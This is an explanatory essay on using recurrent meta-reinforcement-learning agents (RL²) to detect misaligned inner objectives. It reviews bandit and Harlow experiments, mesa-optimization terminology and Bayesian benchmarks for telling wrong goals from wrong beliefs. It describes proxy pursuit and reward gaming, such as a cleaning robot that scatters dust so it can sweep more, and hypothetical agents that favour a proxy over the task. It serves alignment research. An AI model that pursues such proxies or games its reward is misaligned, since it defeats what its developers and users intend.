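# Experiments on misaligned inner objectives that meta-reinforcement learning of 2018 could have supported

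## How a recurrent network learns to learn from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that it collects more reward later. Meta-reinforcement learning runs this training over many related problems to try to produce a program that can itself learn a new problem of the same kind within a few tries. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, and Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, reported a simple way to do this at almost the same time. Each group trained a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, and found that the trained network adapted to unfamiliar problems even though its weights no longer changed. This method is called recurrent meta-reinforcement learning, or RL² for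 short.

Such a system contains two learning processes, which may optimize for different things. The training algorithm adjusts the network to increase reward. The learning inside the finished network is a product of that training, and it could in principle optimize for something that merely accompanied reward during training. The question is whether anyone in 2018, with the agents then available, could have caught one pursuing something other than its training reward. This question is partly historical, since the usual vocabulary for it dates from 2019, but researchers still study these agents, now under the name in-context reinforcement learning. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits Duan and colleagues with an early form of the standard hypothesis about them, that the network runs a reinforcement learning algorithm in its activations. According to *Safe In-Context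 Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the field has overlooked how safely these agents generalize to tasks unlike those in training.

### The two loops

The outer loop is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the network's weights, slowly, over a great many tasks. A task is one problem drawn from a distribution, such as one particular maze. The inner loop is the adaptation that the network's changing activations carry out while the weights stay fixed, and "inner learner" is a convenient name for whatever does the adapting. All interaction with one task between two resets of the network's memory makes up a lifetime. A lifetime may hold several episodes, each a single run from a start state to an end state. (The founding papers use these words differently: a lifetime is an "episode" for Wang and colleagues and a "trial" for Duan and colleagues.)

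In the version of Duan and colleagues, training goes as follows.

1. The training program draws a task at random and blanks the network's memory.
2. At every step the network receives the current observation, its own last action, the reward which that action earned, and a flag showing whether an episode has just ended.
3. The network combines this input with its memory, updates the memory, and puts out a probability for each available action. The program picks an action accordingly.
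4. When an episode ends, another begins in the same task, and the memory carries over. In a maze, the network can use on its second run what it came across on its first.
5. When the lifetime ends, the program blanks the memory again and draws a new task.
6. After a batch of lifetimes, the outer loop adjusts the weights so as to raise the total reward per lifetime.

For their simplest problems, Wang and colleagues gave the network only the last action, the last reward and a count of the steps so far, omitting the observation and the end flag. Duan and colleagues also tried networks that reset part of their memory at each episode boundary, and saw no improvement.

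Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, write what the outer loop maximizes as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau \mid M,\theta)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{HT} \gamma^t r_t\right]\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, M for a task from the training distribution p(M), and τ for the sequence of events in one lifetime on that task. The reward at step t is r_t, a lifetime has H episodes of T steps each, and the discount factor γ, at most 1, makes later reward count for somewhat less. The formula sums the reward over a whole lifetime and averages that sum over tasks.

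The network's policy, its rule for choosing actions, is a function of everything that has happened in the lifetime so far:

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid x_0, a_0, r_0, \ldots, x_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, x_t)$$

with x for observations and a for actions. In an ordinary reinforcement learning problem where the agent can observe the full state, the latest x would be enough. It is not enough here, because nothing in x tells the network which task it is in. As long as different tasks call for different behaviour, Duan and colleagues argue, the network can only do well by piecing together its past actions and rewards and changing course as it goes.

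Summing reward over the whole lifetime also lets the outer loop train the network to explore without anyone programming it to, because an action that yields little reward now can lead to more later by revealing where the reward lies. Some other meta-learning setups leave the first few episodes out of the sum, which reduces the penalty for risky exploration, but RL² counts every step from the first. The best possible policy under this objective, which Beck and colleagues call Bayes-optimal, always takes the action with the highest expected return given what remains uncertain about the task. RL² training approximates that policy for one particular distribution of tasks, and Beck and colleagues warn that the result may generalize poorly outside it.

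### A two-armed bandit with frozen weights

The simplest experiment by Wang and colleagues shows all of this at a small scale. A bandit is a problem with a few levers, or arms, each of which gives a reward at random with its own fixed probability. Theirs had two arms, which gave a reward of 1 with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and otherwise nothing. The program drew both probabilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 at the start of each lifetime, which lasted 100 pulls. After 20,000 training lifetimes, the experimenters froze the weights by setting the learning rate to zero and ran the network on 300 new bandits.

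The network's activations still change at that point. If the network pulls the left arm and gets nothing, it receives "left" and "0" as inputs at the next step. These inputs shift the activations, which may raise the probability of trying the right arm. A run of rewards from the right arm shifts the activations further. The weights determine how each outcome changes the activations, much as a written learning rule determines how a data point changes an estimate. At the end of the lifetime, the activations reset and the network loses everything it had learned about those two arms.

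To measure how well this works, Wang and colleagues used regret, the expected reward lost by not always taking the best action. For a bandit b played for T pulls it is

$$R_T(b) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^*(b) - \mu_{a_t}(b)\right)$$

where μ* is the expected payout of the better arm and μ with the subscript a_t that of the arm actually pulled. If the arms pay with probabilities 0.8 and 0.3, every pull of the worse arm adds 0.5, whether or not it happens to pay. An agent pulling at random on their bandits would lose 1/6 of a reward per pull on average, or just under 17 over the lifetime.

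They compared the network with three algorithms that people had designed by hand:

- Gittins indices: compute one number for each arm that reflects both its estimated payout and the value of learning more about it, then pull the arm with the highest number.
- Thompson sampling: for each arm draw one guess at its payout from the range that the evidence so far leaves plausible, then pull the arm with the highest guess.
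- UCB (upper confidence bound): add to each arm's average payout a bonus that is larger the less often the agent has pulled it, then pull the arm with the highest total.

The frozen network had lower regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, but higher regret than Gittins indices. That is a good result for an algorithm nobody wrote, but the curve averages the top five of 100 randomly chosen training settings, so it doesn't show typical performance. However, Wang and colleagues picked those five on one half of the test bandits and reported their performance on the other half.

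Duan and colleagues ran a larger comparison with more arms, and reported total reward instead of regret. Each number below is an average over 1,000 bandits.

| Arms | Pulls per lifetime | Random | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 100 | 49.9 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

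Over 100 pulls, Gittins indices are a very strong benchmark but not a strict upper limit, so RL² can edge past them, as it does in the middle row. Both papers call the indices Bayes-optimal, but the classical theorem applies to endless play with discounted rewards, which is the case Duan and colleagues describe, and not to the finite-horizon case that Wang and colleagues describe. Duan and colleagues also had to approximate the indices, so their benchmark was not exact.

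In the last row, RL² earns about 25 fewer rewards than Gittins indices. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same network architecture to imitate recorded play by the Gittins method, and it reached the Gittins level. So the network could represent the better strategy, but the outer loop had failed to find it. An agent may miss reward only because its training stopped short, so a shortfall alone doesn't show that its inner learner is misdirected.

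### Outer objective, inner objective, proxy, mesa-optimizer

We would expect low regret on bandits from the training distribution both from an agent that pursues reward and from one that pursues something else that always accompanies reward on those bandits. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms for this distinction.

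The outer objective (also called the "base objective") is what the training algorithm maximizes. If a maze agent earns a point whenever it reaches a door, its outer objective is reaching doors. The inner objective is what the trained agent's behaviour or internal computation is directed towards. If every door in training happened to be red, the agent might learn to head for red things, and nobody would notice until it met a maze with blue doors and a red object that was not a door.

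A proxy is something that correlated with reward in training and that an agent may pursue instead of reward. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that aims to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. This aim gets the floors clean in training, but given the chance, the robot would scatter the dust again to have more to sweep.

A mesa-optimizer is a learned model that itself searches for actions or plans that score well on an objective of its own. An example would be a network that internally tried out many routes through a maze and followed the one that scored highest on its own objective. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-objective" only for the criterion inside a model that searches, and "behavioural objective" for the aim an observer would infer from what the system does.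 The term "inner objective" covers both, which is useful when a network's inner workings are hard to read.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) predicts mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of its time, and names the work of Wang's and Duan's groups as the existing research closest to producing it. It says only that the two groups "claim" their networks carry out a learning procedure of their own. Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* describes RL² as a form of learned optimization without that qualification. Whether an agent like the bandit agent uses any search to adapt is a separate question, and its behaviour can be directed at the wrong goal either way.

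In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger explained why observing an agent in training is not enough to determine what it aims at. In his example, developers train a model on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then give it larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. The model may fail to navigate the larger mazes, or it may navigate them and go to either the exit or the arrow. A model that aims at exits and one that aims at arrows behave identically on every training maze, so developers can distinguish them only by changing the maze. An experiment on RL² agents also needs a proxy that is indistinguishable from reward during training, and a test task in which pursuing the proxy leads to different behavior from pursuing reward.

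### An agent that observes its own reward

RL² agents receive their reward as an input, which bears directly on such a test. Most reinforcement learning policies never observe their reward. A network that learns to walk, for example, takes in joint angles and outputs forces, while the reward goes only to the training algorithm, which uses it to adjust the weights. The essay *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* compares this kind of training to breeding from the dogs that sit on command and killing the rest, without ever giving a dog a biscuit. On that view, there is no reason to assume that a trained model aims at reward, since reward only selected its parameters.

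A related essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, sets a fairly demanding test for calling a system a reward optimizer. The system must reliably prefer getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. A note added in September 2023 limits the essay's claims to model-free policy-gradient training, which adjusts the policy directly and uses no model of the environment. The outer loops of Wang and of Duan use such methods, yet their networks do receive reward as an input, because each observation includes the reward from the previous step. Beck and colleagues explain that the inner learner needs this input because the unknown task includes an unknown reward function, which it could not identify without observing reward. In the bandit experiment, agents without that input performed at chance.

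An agent can receive reward without aiming at it. A payout gives the bandit agent evidence about which arm is better, and an agent could use that evidence well in pursuit of some other aim. Hubinger and colleagues expect proxies to have an advantage where a model's inputs carry little easily used information about the outer objective, as with early humans, who could not have inferred the existence of genes from what they saw. An RL² network is in nearly the opposite position because it receives its reward as an input at every step, so a misdirected inner learner should be comparatively hard to find there. But they also note that information about the outer objective can enter through a model's inputs without becoming part of what the model aims at, and that an objective represented in this way may be less stable.

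Wang and colleagues describe two copies of the reward going out in parallel, one to the network as an input and one to the outer loop, which uses it to change the weights. The copies are equal throughout training, so an agent that aims at a high number on its reward input would act the same on every bandit as an agent that aims at pulling the better arm. Once the weights are frozen, the outer loop no longer uses its copy, and an experimenter can change the one that the network receives.

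## What could be trained by the end of 2018

To test the effect of changing a frozen network's reward input, an experimenter in 2018 needed a network that had learned its tasks well and some reason to suspect that it might pursue the wrong thing. Such networks had existed since November 2016, when both founding papers came out. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) still treats RL² as the first landmark among meta-learners that adapt through memory. The suspicion existed in general terms, but it seems nobody had yet connected it to these networks in print.

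### What one agent cost to train

The bandit agent of Wang and colleagues was very small. Its core was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps and forgets. The LSTM had 48 units, which works out to about 10,000 weights. Training ran on a single thread, so the agent played one bandit at a time.

Duan and colleagues used 256 gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are similar to LSTM units but have fewer gates. Their outer loop collected a large batch of experience before each weight update. The step counts in this table were calculated from the published settings, and neither group reported these totals. The counts for Duan's group are upper limits, because the settings give a maximum number of updates. These counts also assume that a batch size of 250,000 means 250,000 steps.

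| Task | Published by | Recurrent units | Training steps (arithmetic) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandits | Wang and colleagues | 48 | 20,000 lifetimes × 100 = 2 million | Lower regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, higher than Gittins indices |
| Bandits with 5, 10 or 50 arms | Duan and colleagues | 256 | up to 1,000 updates × 250,000 = 250 million | Close to the best hand-designed method, except with 50 arms and 500 pulls |
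| Random tabular problems | Duan and colleagues | 256 | up to 10,000 updates × 250,000 = 2.5 billion | Best of eight methods at 10, 25 and 50 episodes per lifetime, fifth at 100 |
| Visual mazes | Duan and colleagues | 256 | up to 5,000 updates × 50,000 = 250 million | Best run reached the target in over 99% of small test mazes |
| Visual Harlow task | Wang and colleagues | 256 and 64, stacked | 100,000 lifetimes × at most 3,600 = at most 360 million | 43% of runs reached the best possible score |

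In a tabular problem, a table gives the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Duan and colleagues generated random problems with 10 states, 5 actions and 10-step episodes. With 10 episodes per lifetime, the network earned an average reward of 156.2, against 150.2 for the best hand-designed method. With 100 episodes, it earned less than the best hand-designed method, 1,913.7 against 1,973.9. Duan and colleagues take the reversal as a sign that the outer loop's problem gets harder as lifetimes get longer.

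The Harlow figure is the least certain. Wang and colleagues compared their networks after 100,000 lifetimes, but they ran 32 threads in parallel. If the count applies to each thread, the limit is 32 times higher. However, a skilled agent finishes a lifetime of this task in 200 to 300 steps, far below the cap of 3,600.

A small research group would have had enough compute for bandit experiments. The full search by Wang's group through 100 training settings took 200 million steps by calculation, fewer than the upper limit for a single bandit agent trained by Duan's group.

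### How often training worked

The bandit curves cover only the best 5 of those 100 settings. The Harlow task is better evidence of reliability because Wang and colleagues reported results for 100 random seeds. A seed is the number that fixes a run's starting weights and other random draws, so the same training setup produces a different network with each seed.

The task comes from a 1949 study by the psychologist Harry Harlow. He showed a monkey two objects, one of which covered some food. The same object covered the food every time, but it was sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. After several rounds, Harlow replaced both objects with new ones. After enough practice, a monkey had to guess only once with each new pair and then chose correctly every time.

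Wang's group turned this into a task on a simulated screen of 84 by 84 pixels. The agent gets a reward of 0.2 for turning its view to a cross in the centre, and then two photographs appear. Turning to one gives a reward of 1, and turning to the other gives -1. The same two photographs appear in all ten rounds of a lifetime but swap sides at random, and every lifetime has a new pair. After training, the experimenters froze the weights and tested the agent on 1,000 photographs it had never seen. From the second round on, successful agents always chose the rewarded photograph, even if they had guessed wrong in the first round.

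With the best training settings, 43% of seeds reached this level when the network had two stacked LSTMs, and 26% did with a single LSTM. Training was also unreliable on the mazes of Duan and colleagues, where performance varied greatly with the starting weights. The published scores come from the best run.

An experiment on inner objectives needs many competent networks, because two networks with equally good scores may have learned different proxies. To get 20 competent agents on the Harlow task, an experimenter should expect to train about 47 stacked networks, or 77 with a single LSTM (arithmetic). Experimenters can legitimately discard the failures as long as they select by reward on the training tasks before looking at results on the altered tasks. Keeping only the top five would leave too few to distinguish a tendency of the training method from chance differences between networks.

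### An unfavourable comparison on control problems

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) independently tested RL² on six standard control problems, and RL² did badly. In CartPole the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright, in MountainCar it pushes a car up a hill, in Acrobot it swings up a two-link pendulum, and in Pendulum it holds a single pendulum upright. In HalfCheetah a simulated two-legged robot has to walk 20 metres, and in Hopper a one-legged robot has to do the same.

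Each problem had a fixed version, a random version that varied the physics within a range, and an extreme version that used values outside that range. The pendulum's length, for example, was 1 in the fixed version, between 0.75 and 1.25 in the random version, and either 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5 in the extreme version. Interpolation was the success rate after training and testing on the random version. Extrapolation was the geometric mean of three success rates, two from training on the fixed version and testing on the random and extreme versions, and one from training on the random version and testing on the extreme version.

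They compared RL² with two ordinary algorithms used on their own, A2C (advantage actor-critic, which Wang's group had used as an outer loop) and PPO (proximal policy optimization). The plain agents did not receive their past actions or rewards, and any memory they had was cleared before each episode. Every method trained for 15,000 episodes. For RL², these were grouped into 7,500 lifetimes of two episodes. In testing, only the second episode of each lifetime counted, so the agent could use the first to adapt. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the six problems and over five repetitions of the whole search for good training settings.

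| Method | Network | Fixed version | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | no memory | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| A2C | recurrent | 81.3 | 72.2 | 60.8 |
| PPO | no memory | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| PPO | recurrent | 26.5 | 41.0 | 21.6 |
| RL² with A2C | recurrent | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | recurrent | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

Packer and colleagues also tested EPOpt, a method that trains on the environments where the agent currently does worst. Combined with PPO and a network without memory, EPOpt reached 85.2% in interpolation, but it mostly failed to train with A2C. RL² did worse than the best plain agents in every setting, including the one where the environment did not vary. RL² therefore struggled mainly to learn the tasks at all, and it also generalized poorly.

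With PPO, a recurrent network did badly even without the RL² set-up, so recurrence itself seems to have been the obstacle. With A2C, the length of the lifetime mattered more. A recurrent A2C network reached 72.2% in interpolation. Giving it past actions, rewards and end flags as inputs, with one episode per lifetime, lowered this to 65.2%. Two episodes per lifetime lowered it to 46.3%, and five to 41.1%. On Acrobot, however, results improved with longer lifetimes. Individual results could also be erratic. On the fixed CartPole, RL² with A2C averaged 20.8% with a standard deviation of 39.6, about what one complete success and four complete failures would give.

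This evidence counts against RL² as a general method, but less against its use for studying inner learners. The training budget was small. Fifteen thousand episodes work out to at most 3 million steps on CartPole and 15 million on the walking robots, while Duan's group allowed up to 250 million for bandits. The control problems also gave an inner learner little to do. Packer and colleagues varied the physics but never the goal or the reward, and a network without memory still succeeded 76.6% of the time in interpolation. One fixed policy was good enough for most variants, whereas no fixed policy beats chance on bandits.

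### Which tasks would have made a good testbed

If a simulated robot falls over under altered physics, we learn nothing about what objective it was pursuing. RL² almost never succeeded on Hopper, with either algorithm, so Hopper would have been useless here. Pendulum was the one clear success. RL² with A2C kept the pendulum up in 100% of fixed, 99.8% of random and 81.8% of extrapolation tests. But a plain A2C network without memory did slightly better still, so Pendulum can be solved without adapting and is poorly suited to studying how an agent adapts.

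Bandits and small tabular problems were the safest choice. They need no graphics, an experimenter can train dozens of seeds, and for the simplest ones it is possible to calculate how an ideal agent would behave. Several richer environments were available as well, most of which Packer and colleagues list in their review of earlier work:

- ViZDoom (2016), built on the video game Doom, which Duan's group used for its mazes.
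- DeepMind Lab (December 2016), a platform for three-dimensional tasks seen in first person.
- AI Safety Gridworlds (November 2017), a set of small two-dimensional grids, each of which tests one safety property. One of them moves the obstacles between training and testing.
- OpenAI's Retro benchmark (April 2018), in which agents play unseen levels of video games and may train further on them.
- CoinRun (December 2018), a platform game with automatically generated levels, in which agents face new levels without further training.

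A well-known demonstration of goal misgeneralization later used CoinRun, but CoinRun came out too late to be used for most of 2018. The gridworlds would have been the natural next step after bandits. They take little compute to simulate, and an experimenter can place objects anywhere, so a proxy can easily be made to coincide with reward in training and then be separated from it afterwards. Experimenters could have started from existing environments, but they would have had to generate many variants of a grid, since RL² needs a distribution of tasks.

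### When the hypotheses appeared

The idea that optimization can produce an optimizer with other goals is much older than these agents. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons*, Wei Dai raised something similar on the mailing list SL4 on 31 December 2003. The name "optimization daemons" comes from an article of that title on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. The article, which the wiki dates to "probably" 2016, uses evolution as its example. Natural selection optimized DNA for reproduction and eventually produced brains that are themselves optimizers. The goals of those brains at first correlated well with reproduction, which is how they came to exist, but later drifted away from it. In February 2017 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote two posts about daemons. In one, she asked whether they would be a problem even for ideal agents.

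The analogy was in print by the time the first RL² agents were running, but it was about natural selection and very powerful future systems. An experimenter could not have learned from it which network to train or what to measure.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (November 2018) introduced a more usable idea. The paper is a research plan for learning a reward function from a user and then training an agent on it. Hubinger and colleagues report that it describes a "reward-result gap", the difference between the reward function used in training and the one an observer would infer from the trained agent's behaviour. An experimenter can measure that gap without looking inside the network. *Embedded Agency* (February 2019) then posed the daemon problem for an imagined agent that is part of the world it reasons about. The problem is how such an agent could think hard about something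 without creating intelligent subsystems that work against its goals.

The paper by Hubinger and colleagues is dated 11 June 2019. They wanted to replace the talk of daemons, which they found misleading because it came out of discussions about humans and evolution and made the optimizer sound like a person. A footnote cites the work of Duan's group as evidence that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms. They also offer hypotheses about when training would produce a mesa-optimizer, with a small model of the main one:

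$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right]$$

P is the total optimization that training can supply, in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. N is the number of different situations, each requiring its own policy. The learned model does x bits of optimization itself whenever it runs, and training uses f(x) bits to find a model that can do this. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into ready-made habits and must be divided among the N situations.

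Suppose, with invented numbers, that P is 1,000 bits and that finding a model capable of 20 bits of search takes 400 of them. With 10 situations, habits alone supply 100 bits per situation. The searching model supplies 80, of which 60 come from dividing the remaining 600 bits among the situations and 20 come from search, so habits do better. With 1,000 situations, habits alone supply 1 bit per situation, while the searching model supplies 0.6 + 20 = 20.6. Varied tasks should therefore favour models that search.

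By this reasoning, RL² agents were promising candidates in 2018, since they faced new tasks in every lifetime. Hubinger and colleagues also expect recurrent networks to be more likely to search, because storing intermediate results gives them more time to compute. They think a network that kept its memory across episodes would be even more likely to search, but call such an architecture "currently completely hypothetical". Duan's group had already built agents in 2016 that carried memory from one episode to the next, though only within a single task. Perhaps Hubinger's group meant memory that lasts longer.

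However, agents are less likely to learn search in the easiest testbeds. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training need not produce a mesa-optimizer there. A two-armed bandit may not require one either, since an agent can do well by keeping a rough tally of the rewards from each arm.

Wang and colleagues got a more suggestive result when they trained another 48-unit network on the "two-step task". One action usually leads to state X and the other usually to state Y, and in each lifetime one of these states yields a reward far more often. Suppose the agent chooses the action that usually leads to Y, lands in X by chance and gets a reward. An agent that only repeats rewarded actions will choose the same action again, while one that plans ahead will switch to the action that usually leads to X. The network switched, which neuroscientists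 usually take as a sign of planning. But Wang's group suspected that the network had learned a good summary of the situation, which can produce the same pattern without planning.

By early September 2019, Hubinger had proposed five experiments in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, a post written as part of research at OpenAI. One is to train an agent that observes its own past reward, then alter that reward at test time. Hubinger recommends an LSTM or a Transformer for this experiment. Another is to train an agent on a reward that several simple objectives explain equally well, then separate those objectives. A third tests whether an agent will use a side-channel that raises its reward in the next episode.

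The reward proposal describes an agent that had already existed for two years and ten months when the proposal appeared. Separating several objectives might have been harder in 2018, because Hubinger expected the network to need an optimization procedure built in as a layer. A commenter suggested SATNet as a source for such a layer, but SATNet dates from May 2019. A proposal about language models uses the example of GPT-2, which OpenAI did not announce until February 2019.

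In 2018, researchers had what they needed for a behavioural test of misaligned inner objectives except the hypothesis. Wang's group was already testing frozen agents on bandits unlike those they had trained on, but only to see how well the learned skill carried over. Researchers also lacked a tool to test for a mesa-optimizer in the strict sense. Even in June 2019, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that nobody could easily tell whether a given network was one, because neural networks were hard to interpret and "optimizer" had no precise general definition.

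## Telling a wrong goal from a wrong belief or a failed skill

An experimenter in 2018 could have frozen an RL² agent's weights, changed its tasks and watched its reward fall. That alone would not have shown a misaligned inner objective, because the agent might instead have had a wrong belief about the new tasks or lacked the skill to do them.

A hypothetical bandit has a red lever and a blue lever. In each lifetime, one lever gives a reward with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25. Red was better in 80% of training lifetimes. The experimenter runs a lifetime in which blue is better, and the agent keeps pulling red.

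- It may lack the skill to learn from the outcomes of its pulls. This would be a capability failure.
- It may pursue reward but still expect red to pay more, as red usually did in training.
- It may pursue something other than reward, such as pulling red levers.

Only a wrong goal is a misaligned inner objective. "Belief" here means just a probability that the agent's memory encodes or that its choices imply.

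### Why beliefs and values are hard to separate

Suppose the agent pulls the lever with the higher expected value. For lever a, after a history h of pulls and outcomes, this is

$$EV(a \mid h) = P(\text{reward} \mid a, h) \times V(a)$$

P is the agent's belief about how likely a lever is to give a reward, and V is how much the agent values a reward from that lever. An agent that pursues only reward has the same V for both levers, say 1.

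If this agent has learned the training frequencies, it starts each lifetime 80% confident that red is better. Its expected value for red is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65, and its expected value for blue is 0.35. A second agent might consider both levers equally likely to be better, but value a reward from red at 1.3 and a reward from blue at 0.7. Its expected values are 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65 and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The two agents differ in what they believe and what they value, but they assign the same expected value to each lever, so nobody could tell them apart by their first choice.

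Watching the two agents learn doesn't distinguish them either, because they make the same choices after every possible history. Every unrewarded pull of red divides the odds that red is better by three, and every rewarded pull multiplies them by three. The first agent starts at odds of 4 to 1 and switches to blue once failures on red outnumber successes by two, when the odds are 4 to 9. The second agent starts at even odds, but its preference for red keeps it pulling red when failures lead by one. When they lead by two, its expected values are 0.39 for red and 0.49 for blue, so it switches at the same point as the first agent.

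This is a small case of a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. The true reward function can be impossible to identify, as Langosco, Koch and colleagues note in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They argue that ordinary reinforcement learning has a similar problem when several features of the environment predict reward in training.

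However, an experimenter who trained the agent knows how often red was better, which an outside observer doesn't. A well-trained agent should have learned that frequency. If it has the 80% belief and also values red at 1.3 and blue at 0.7, it will switch only when failures lead by three, which is later than an agent with the same belief would switch if it pursued only reward.

### The Bayesian benchmark

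The experimenter first calculates a Bayesian benchmark, which is what an ideal agent would do if it maximized reward and believed that tasks still came from the training distribution. The experimenter then gives the real agent evidence that should correct its beliefs within the lifetime, and measures how much longer than the benchmark it persists in its original behavior.

The benchmark is easy to calculate for the two levers because pulling either one is equally informative about which is better. The ideal agent therefore has no reason to explore and pulls whichever is more likely to be better. When blue is better, red fails three times for every success, so red's failures outnumber its successes by two after four pulls on average, and by three after six.

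Persisting with red for two extra pulls would be weak evidence of a wrong goal. An agent that pursues only reward would also wait until failures led by three if it had learned the training frequency badly and started out between 90% and about 96% confident in red. Persisting for much longer is harder to explain this way. A reward-pursuing agent would still pull red when failures lead by ten, which takes 20 pulls on average, only if it had started with odds of more than 59,000 to 1 on red. Training would have given it no grounds for such odds, because blue was better in one lifetime out of five.

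The following calculations show the trade-off in choosing a training frequency. The last column gives the average reward an agent would lose in training by always pulling red, compared with always pulling the better lever.

| Training lifetimes with red better | Lead of failures at which the benchmark switches | Average pulls before switching, if blue is better | Reward lost per pull in training by always pulling red |
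|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 4 | 0.1 |
| 95% | 3 | 6 | 0.025 |
| 99% | 5 | 10 | 0.005 |
| 100% | never | never | 0 |

If red is always better in training, the outer loop has no reason to discourage a preference for red. But the benchmark, an ideal agent, would never switch to blue either, because it would consider a better blue lever impossible, so persisting with red is uninformative. If red is better only 80% of the time, persistence would be informative, but an agent that favours red loses a lot of reward, so the outer loop will probably train the preference away. Rare exceptions look like the best compromise. If red is better 99% of the time, an agent that prefers red loses very little reward in training, and the benchmark still switches to blue after about ten pulls.

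With so few exceptions, though, the agent might never learn to switch at all, which would be a failed skill. One remedy would be to include many training lifetimes with levers of other colours, each equally likely to be the better one. If the agent switches promptly between green and yellow but not from red to blue, it can learn from outcomes. It might still have learned an exaggerated belief about red, so the test lifetimes need to be long.

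This method works only where someone can calculate the benchmark. Wang and colleagues call the optimal strategy intractable except for a very limited set of bandits. For larger tasks, an experimenter would have to use an approximation or choose a test in which the right response is obvious.

### How close trained agents come to the benchmark

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) gives a theoretical reason to expect RL² agents to perform near the benchmark on their training tasks. It says that meta-learning produces near-optimal strategies "by construction", because training on sampled tasks approximates the expected cost over all the possibilities.

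In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared meta-trained agents with Bayes-optimal ones on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits for which they could calculate optimal behaviour. Each lifetime lasted 20 steps, and the bandit agents had 256 LSTM units. The ten networks trained on each task performed almost exactly as well as the Bayes-optimal agent. They behaved differently early in training but converged on the same behaviour.

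They also compared how the networks and the ideal agents kept track of what had happened. They trained a separate network to translate one system's internal states into the other's, and checked whether the translated states led to the same outputs. Translating a trained network's states into the ideal agent's states worked very well. The reverse was less accurate, probably because the networks store distinctions that don't matter for the task. For example, an ideal agent estimating a coin's bias has the same internal state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, while a network may have two different states.

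These results make the Bayesian benchmark a sensible default prediction for a well-trained agent. They are not evidence that the agents pursue reward, because the bandit comparison used only total reward, and an agent that followed a perfect proxy would collect the same reward on training tasks. Mikulik and colleagues also caution that on more complex tasks the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy, or training may fail to find it.

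An experiment on restless bandits by Wang and colleagues shows that beliefs can also concern how quickly a task changes. The two arms paid with probabilities p and 1 − p, and p changed during each lifetime, slowly in some lifetimes and quickly in others. The agent could only tell which kind of lifetime it was in from its rewards. To measure how fast it learned, the experimenters fitted the Rescorla–Wagner rule to its choices:

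$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

Q is the estimated payout of an arm, r is the latest reward, and α is the learning rate. Suppose an arm with an estimate of 0.9 fails three times in a row. With α at 0.5, the estimate drops to 0.11, but with α at 0.1 it drops only to 0.66. Staying with a failing arm for a few pulls can therefore be correct if the agent has reason to think the task is stable.

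The network's estimated learning rates were higher in lifetimes with fast changes, and a model that allowed different rates in different blocks of lifetimes described the network better than one with a fixed rate. As a check, the experimenters fitted the same models to choices generated by a Rescorla–Wagner learner with a fixed rate, and there the variable rate did not improve the fit. The network also had lower regret than the best fixed-rate learner. It did not follow the Rescorla–Wagner rule exactly, since allowing for occasional unexplained choices improved the fit further. The benchmark in a test of inner objectives therefore has to include the rate of change that the agent experienced in training. Otherwise an experimenter could mistake a justified slowness to switch arms for a preference for a particular arm.

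An agent can also fall short of the benchmark because it has learned a simpler strategy. In *Where Do Heuristics Come From?*, Binz and Endres (2019) trained recurrent agents on two-armed bandits with ten pulls per lifetime, varying how strongly they penalized complexity in the network's weights. Heavily penalized networks had higher regret and chose mainly by estimated value. With weaker penalties, the networks' strategies were closer to that of an unrestricted network, which also took uncertainty into account. All these agents were trained on the same reward, so a departure from ideal exploration doesn't by itself imply a different goal.

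An experimenter should therefore first measure each agent's shortfall on the training tasks, then count only the additional persistence it shows on the changed tasks. This correction is imperfect, because a simple strategy may work well on the training tasks and badly elsewhere.

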